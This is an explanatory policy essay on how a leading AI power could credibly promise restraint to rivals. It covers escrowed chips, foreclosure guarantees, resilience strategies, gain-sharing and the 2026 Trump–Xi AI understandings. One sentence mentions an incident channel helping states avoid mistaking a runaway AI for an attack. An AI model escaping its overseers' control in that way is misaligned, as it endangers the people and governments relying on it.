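Patell and Guest see two difficulties, which AI makes worse. The first is *power shift*. The penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh the gains from domination even after the leader has become far stronger, when ordinary penalties may no longer hurt. Other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a leader that has outgrown them all may not need those deals. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. A financial deposit would also become less of a deterrent as the leader grew. If the leader deposited a tenth of its yearly output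 and its economy then doubled every year, the deposit would be worth little more than 1 percent of its yearly output after three years.

The second is *type shift*, the possibility that the leader's aims will change. A new government may be more aggressive than the one that made the promise, or the same officials may change once they hold great power. Suppose, in the model, that domination would mean a loss of 100 for the rival and a preventive war a loss of 20. The rival then keeps the peace only if it thinks a restrained leader has at most a 20 percent chance of turning aggressive. The United States elects a president every four years, so a rival can hardly ignore that chance.

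### What the United States could actually do

Some measures need no new technology. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. They also propose appointing officials with a record of restraint and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Laws would help with type shift because they also apply to the next president, but past proposals and current law have gaps. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, while an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The law on covert action also lets a president keep most of Congress uninformed for long periods.

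A stronger option is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it breaks its promise. If the third party had to return the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore propose keeping many of the leader's AI chips in a country it doesn't control. The leader could use them remotely for as long as it liked, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked.

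This is the most promising of their ideas, because the deposit never has to end and the leader loses little as long as it behaves. But the deposit would have to be very large. By Epoch AI's count of computing power added since 2022, the United States would need to lose about 86 percent of its share to fall to China's level. A smaller loss might still deter the leader, but perhaps not if its remaining computing power were enough to win. The host would also have to be willing to act against the strongest state in the world, which might try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that the leader would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

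They also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make domination difficult or impossible even for a leader that wanted it. AI developers might remove dangerous abilities from their systems, or build systems that refuse to help with an attack even when the government asks. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. The rival would also have to check every system it knew about and satisfy itself that there were no secret ones. A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that led to weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

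Similar guarantees could apply to weapons. *Active shields* would fire only after an enemy had attacked, but their owner would have a reason to fake an attack and the enemy would have a reason to hide one. A missile that shuts itself down over foreign territory is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Another idea is to lock or destroy the leader's own assets automatically if it strikes first. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. European governments used it in September 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. If large states can ignore automatic penalties on Iran, such penalties would be even harder to enforce against a dominant leader. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept these limits on its sovereignty today.

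### Certainty and doubt

Restraint is hardest when rivals are sure that the leader will gain overwhelming power and want to use it. Patell and Guest doubt that rivals will be so sure. Rivals may not know whether AI can give one country such power, whether the United States is about to get it, or whether it would use it. They may also expect to catch up, in which case the leader's promise of restraint only has to last until they do.

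With the earlier numbers, a rival that doubts the United States will become dominant tolerates a higher risk of American aggression. A rival certain of American dominance keeps the peace only if it sees at most a 20 percent chance that the United States will be aggressive. If it thinks dominance has a one-in-three chance, it accepts up to a 60 percent chance of aggression. If it puts the chance of dominance below one in five, it keeps the peace whatever it thinks of American intentions.

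This is the strongest part of their case, but the leader has little control over that doubt. One striking demonstration of AI could remove it, and reassurance can weaken it, since special rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are coming. Some of the stronger guarantees would need years of technical work, so a leader that waited until its rivals were frightened would have only its weakest measures ready.

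### Strategies based on resilience

Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive as one sudden leap, so his strategy, *Resilient Equilibrium*, depends less on binding a dominant state. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, and protect its data centres, infrastructure and population against attacks and accidents.

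Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The terms are also lopsided. The leader would give up little by promising not to attack if it could win simply by growing faster, while the laggard would lose its last means of stopping the leader. The laggard would gain some protection, since a state with a monopoly on AGI might attack to keep it. But its rival would still be investing in staying ahead, and the laggard most fears the peace that comes afterwards. The strategy is sensible if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, but much weaker if he is wrong.

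Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies even less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and try to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, without seeking to win the race or slow it. This requires money and patience from the leader. A government confident of surviving second place has less reason to cut corners or attack.

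The ability to ride out an attack would reassure the leader more than its rivals. Defences can look threatening when the leading state builds them, because a country that can stop retaliation can attack more safely. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly for that reason.

### Sharing the gains

A leader could also give its rivals a stake in its success. In the earlier example, AI enlarges the prize from 1 to 10 and the leader's chance of winning a war rises to 95 percent. The rival expects 0.4 if it waits and 0.48 if it fights now. A dependable payment of just over 0.08, less than 1 percent of the enlarged prize, would make waiting better for the rival.

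A leader that offers its rival money or access to its models would find it hard to make the offer dependable, because it could withdraw either at any time. Washington's June 2026 order to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models showed how quickly access can end. Handing over chips or the models themselves would be much harder to reverse, but it would strengthen the rival's army. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. So the leader would be least willing to make the gifts its rival would trust most. A rival that cares mainly about its independence may not want money at all.

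The closest historical attempt at sharing was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs, and would have given it no veto over punishments. An offer to share AI would also raise the question of who gives something up first.

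### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments put only part of the outcome in writing.

| Subject | In writing | Only a spoken account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Both governments announced them in September | The talks would share testing methods |
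| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it in September | It would carry direct alerts about serious incidents |
| Military crisis communication | China's September list promises a memorandum "as soon as possible" | None |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | No joint text | Both leaders agreed that humans must always be involved |

China's September text is item 7 in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where China's uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had accepted the term. But Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so the two governments had not agreed on anything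 specific to superintelligence as Hendrycks or Patell and Guest use the word.

The details in the last column come from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He described the talks and the alert channel before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement on military AI. In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans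 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

By contrast, the White House's written account of the November 2024 meeting between President Biden and Xi included their agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A spoken promise is easier to deny or reinterpret. Bessent first described the new promise as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only major operations.

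Even a written and faithfully kept promise would not address the fear behind preventive war, because a human can order the domination of another country. The incident channel is more useful because it could give one side the information it needs to avoid mistaking an accident or a runaway AI for an attack. Patell and Guest class private assurances as cheap talk, but they value regular diplomacy because governments can use it to negotiate stronger commitments later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August, but they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

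In the same interview, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead and that the United States would continue restricting China's access to chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.
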